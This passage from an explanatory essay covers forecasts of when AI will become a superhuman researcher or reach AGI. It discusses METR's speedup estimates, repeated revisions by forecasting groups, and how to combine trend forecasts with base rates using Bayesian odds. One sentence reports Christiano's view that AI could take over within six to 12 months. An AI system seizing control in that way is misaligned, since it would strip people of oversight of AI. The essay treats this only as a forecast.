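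The forecasters' most important evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was contributing to the research. They calculated that this contribution alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, then used several methods to estimate when AI would replace human researchers.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
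| Extend the productivity gains that people report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, since they draw on much of the same evidence, especially from Anthropic. If METR overestimated how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research, several of the dates are too early.

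The February date also relies on model runs that were very unlikely. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. Keeping only the runs that match the speedup ignores the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the surprise but didn't reach a firm conclusion.

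The group's forecasts have also changed repeatedly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date for automating programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because he had lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need, from three years of work to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

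In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) moved their dates only slightly, but they acknowledged a basic problem with this method, which is that it isn't clear which time horizon would be enough to automate programming, or whether any finite one would be. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extend that trend.

*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article about AI speeding up research, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano, who used to consider a slow takeoff more likely than a fast one, now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months.

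Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also says that anyone who believed Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their own progress should have changed their forecast months earlier. If he is right, part of the sudden change in forecasts happened because people were slow to take existing evidence seriously.

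### Adding a jump to a trend forecast

These forecasts mostly extend trends, while the history of technology also suggests a small chance of a jump. To combine the two, imagine that trends give AI a 40% chance of reaching some goal by a certain date, and that there is a separate 3% chance of a jump large enough to reach it. The goal stays out of reach only if both fail to happen:

1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.03) = 41.8%

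The jump adds only 1.8 percentage points, because it makes a difference only in the 60% of cases where the trend falls short. Adding 40% and 3% would give 43%, but would double-count the cases in which both happen.

A 3% chance of a jump is reasonable for a period of a few years. Sempere's adjusted rate gives about 1.8% for three years and 5.5% for ten. The chance of a jump adds proportionally more when the trend forecast is low. If the trend gives only a 5% chance, adding a 3% chance of a jump raises the total to almost 8%.

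This formula assumes that the jump and the trend are independent and that the 40% doesn't already include jumps. A leap of a few months should already fall within the trend forecast's margin of error. The 3% should cover only leaps that are well outside that margin and large enough to reach the goal.

### How strong the evidence must be

A waiting-time prior covers every way of reaching AGI, including steady progress, so adding it to a trend forecast would count that possibility twice. A forecaster can instead start from the prior and update it on recent progress.

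This is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 4% chance means odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, then says:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives by the date than if it doesn't. Someone who starts from a 4% chance, or odds of 1 to 24, needs a ratio of 24 to reach a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1.

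| Prior chance of AGI by 2036 | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 891 |
| 2.6% | 37 | 337 |
| 4% | 24 | 216 |
| 8% | 11.5 | 104 |

The 2.6% comes from counting calendar years of failure up to the end of 2026, and the 8% is Davidson's central estimate from 2021.

A ratio of 24 is high but not absurd. It would follow if AI could do a week's worth of human work by 2026 in 60% of the cases where AGI arrives by 2036, but in only 2.5% of the cases where it doesn't. Nobody can measure these percentages, but the second is plausibly low because, under the prior, if AGI doesn't arrive by 2036, it is probably centuries away. We would then expect AI to be much less capable today.

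Independent pieces of evidence can add up quickly. Three with a likelihood ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 27, which is enough to raise a probability of 4% above 50%. But METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index mostly rise together, so someone who has already updated on one should update much less on the other.

Reaching 50% for a date as close as 2027 is much harder. The calendar model gives AGI a 1 in 370 chance of arriving that year, so the ratio would have to be 369. General signs that AGI is near can make 2027 far more likely than 2395, but they do little to distinguish 2027 from 2030. If such signs raised the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 to 90% without favoring any of the ten years, 2027 would get only about 9%. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% for a similar milestone therefore depends heavily on evidence about how fast AI is accelerating. Mowshowitz notes that small differences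 in acceleration can shift the date a lot.

### When to trust the measurements

Measurements should count for more than base rates when they track something close to the goal and the forecast covers only a few years. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, cites research showing that short-term technology forecasts generally do better than long-term ones, and numerical forecasts better than qualitative ones. For AI, predictions from models had generally done better than intuition. The best-known successful forecast, of when a program would beat Kasparov, could use a rating that directly compared programs with people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that most other AI forecasts failed partly because they concerned human-level AI, for which there was no such measure.

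AI now has many measures, but it is unclear how high a score on any of them would amount to AGI. A base rate is therefore still useful for forecasting AGI, as well as goals that current tests hardly measure, such as cheap robots that can do most physical work.

Base rates matter more for distant dates too. In Farmer and Lafond's cost model, error in the estimated rate of progress matters as much as random surprises once a forecast looks as many years ahead as the data cover. The faster AI trend began in 2024, so by this standard, forecasts beyond about 2029 depend mostly on a rate that nobody has measured for long, and a forecast for 2060 that only extends the trend is close to a guess.

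Even for nearer dates, a forecaster can allow for the possibility that the measurements are misleading. If there is an 80% chance that a trend forecast of 40% is sound, and otherwise the best guess is a prior of 4%, the combined chance is:

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 4% = 32.8%

A simple average would give 22%, which makes sense only if the measurements have a 50% chance of being useless. Fallbacks other than the prior are also possible, since Todd's results show that a trend forecast can be too slow.

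Finally, base rates are a good check on overconfidence in both directions. Someone who starts at 4% and ends up 99% sure of AGI by 2036 needs evidence that is almost 2,400 times more likely if AGI arrives by then than if it doesn't. That is hard to get from benchmarks that often overstate how useful AI is at real work. Very low estimates need strong evidence too. At the end of 2022, the calendar model gave about a 5% chance of AGI by 2043. Lowering that to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% takes evidence that is about 14 times more likely if AGI misses the date than if it meets it. Their stricter definition can justify part of the difference, but they need good evidence about chips, robots and politics for the rest.
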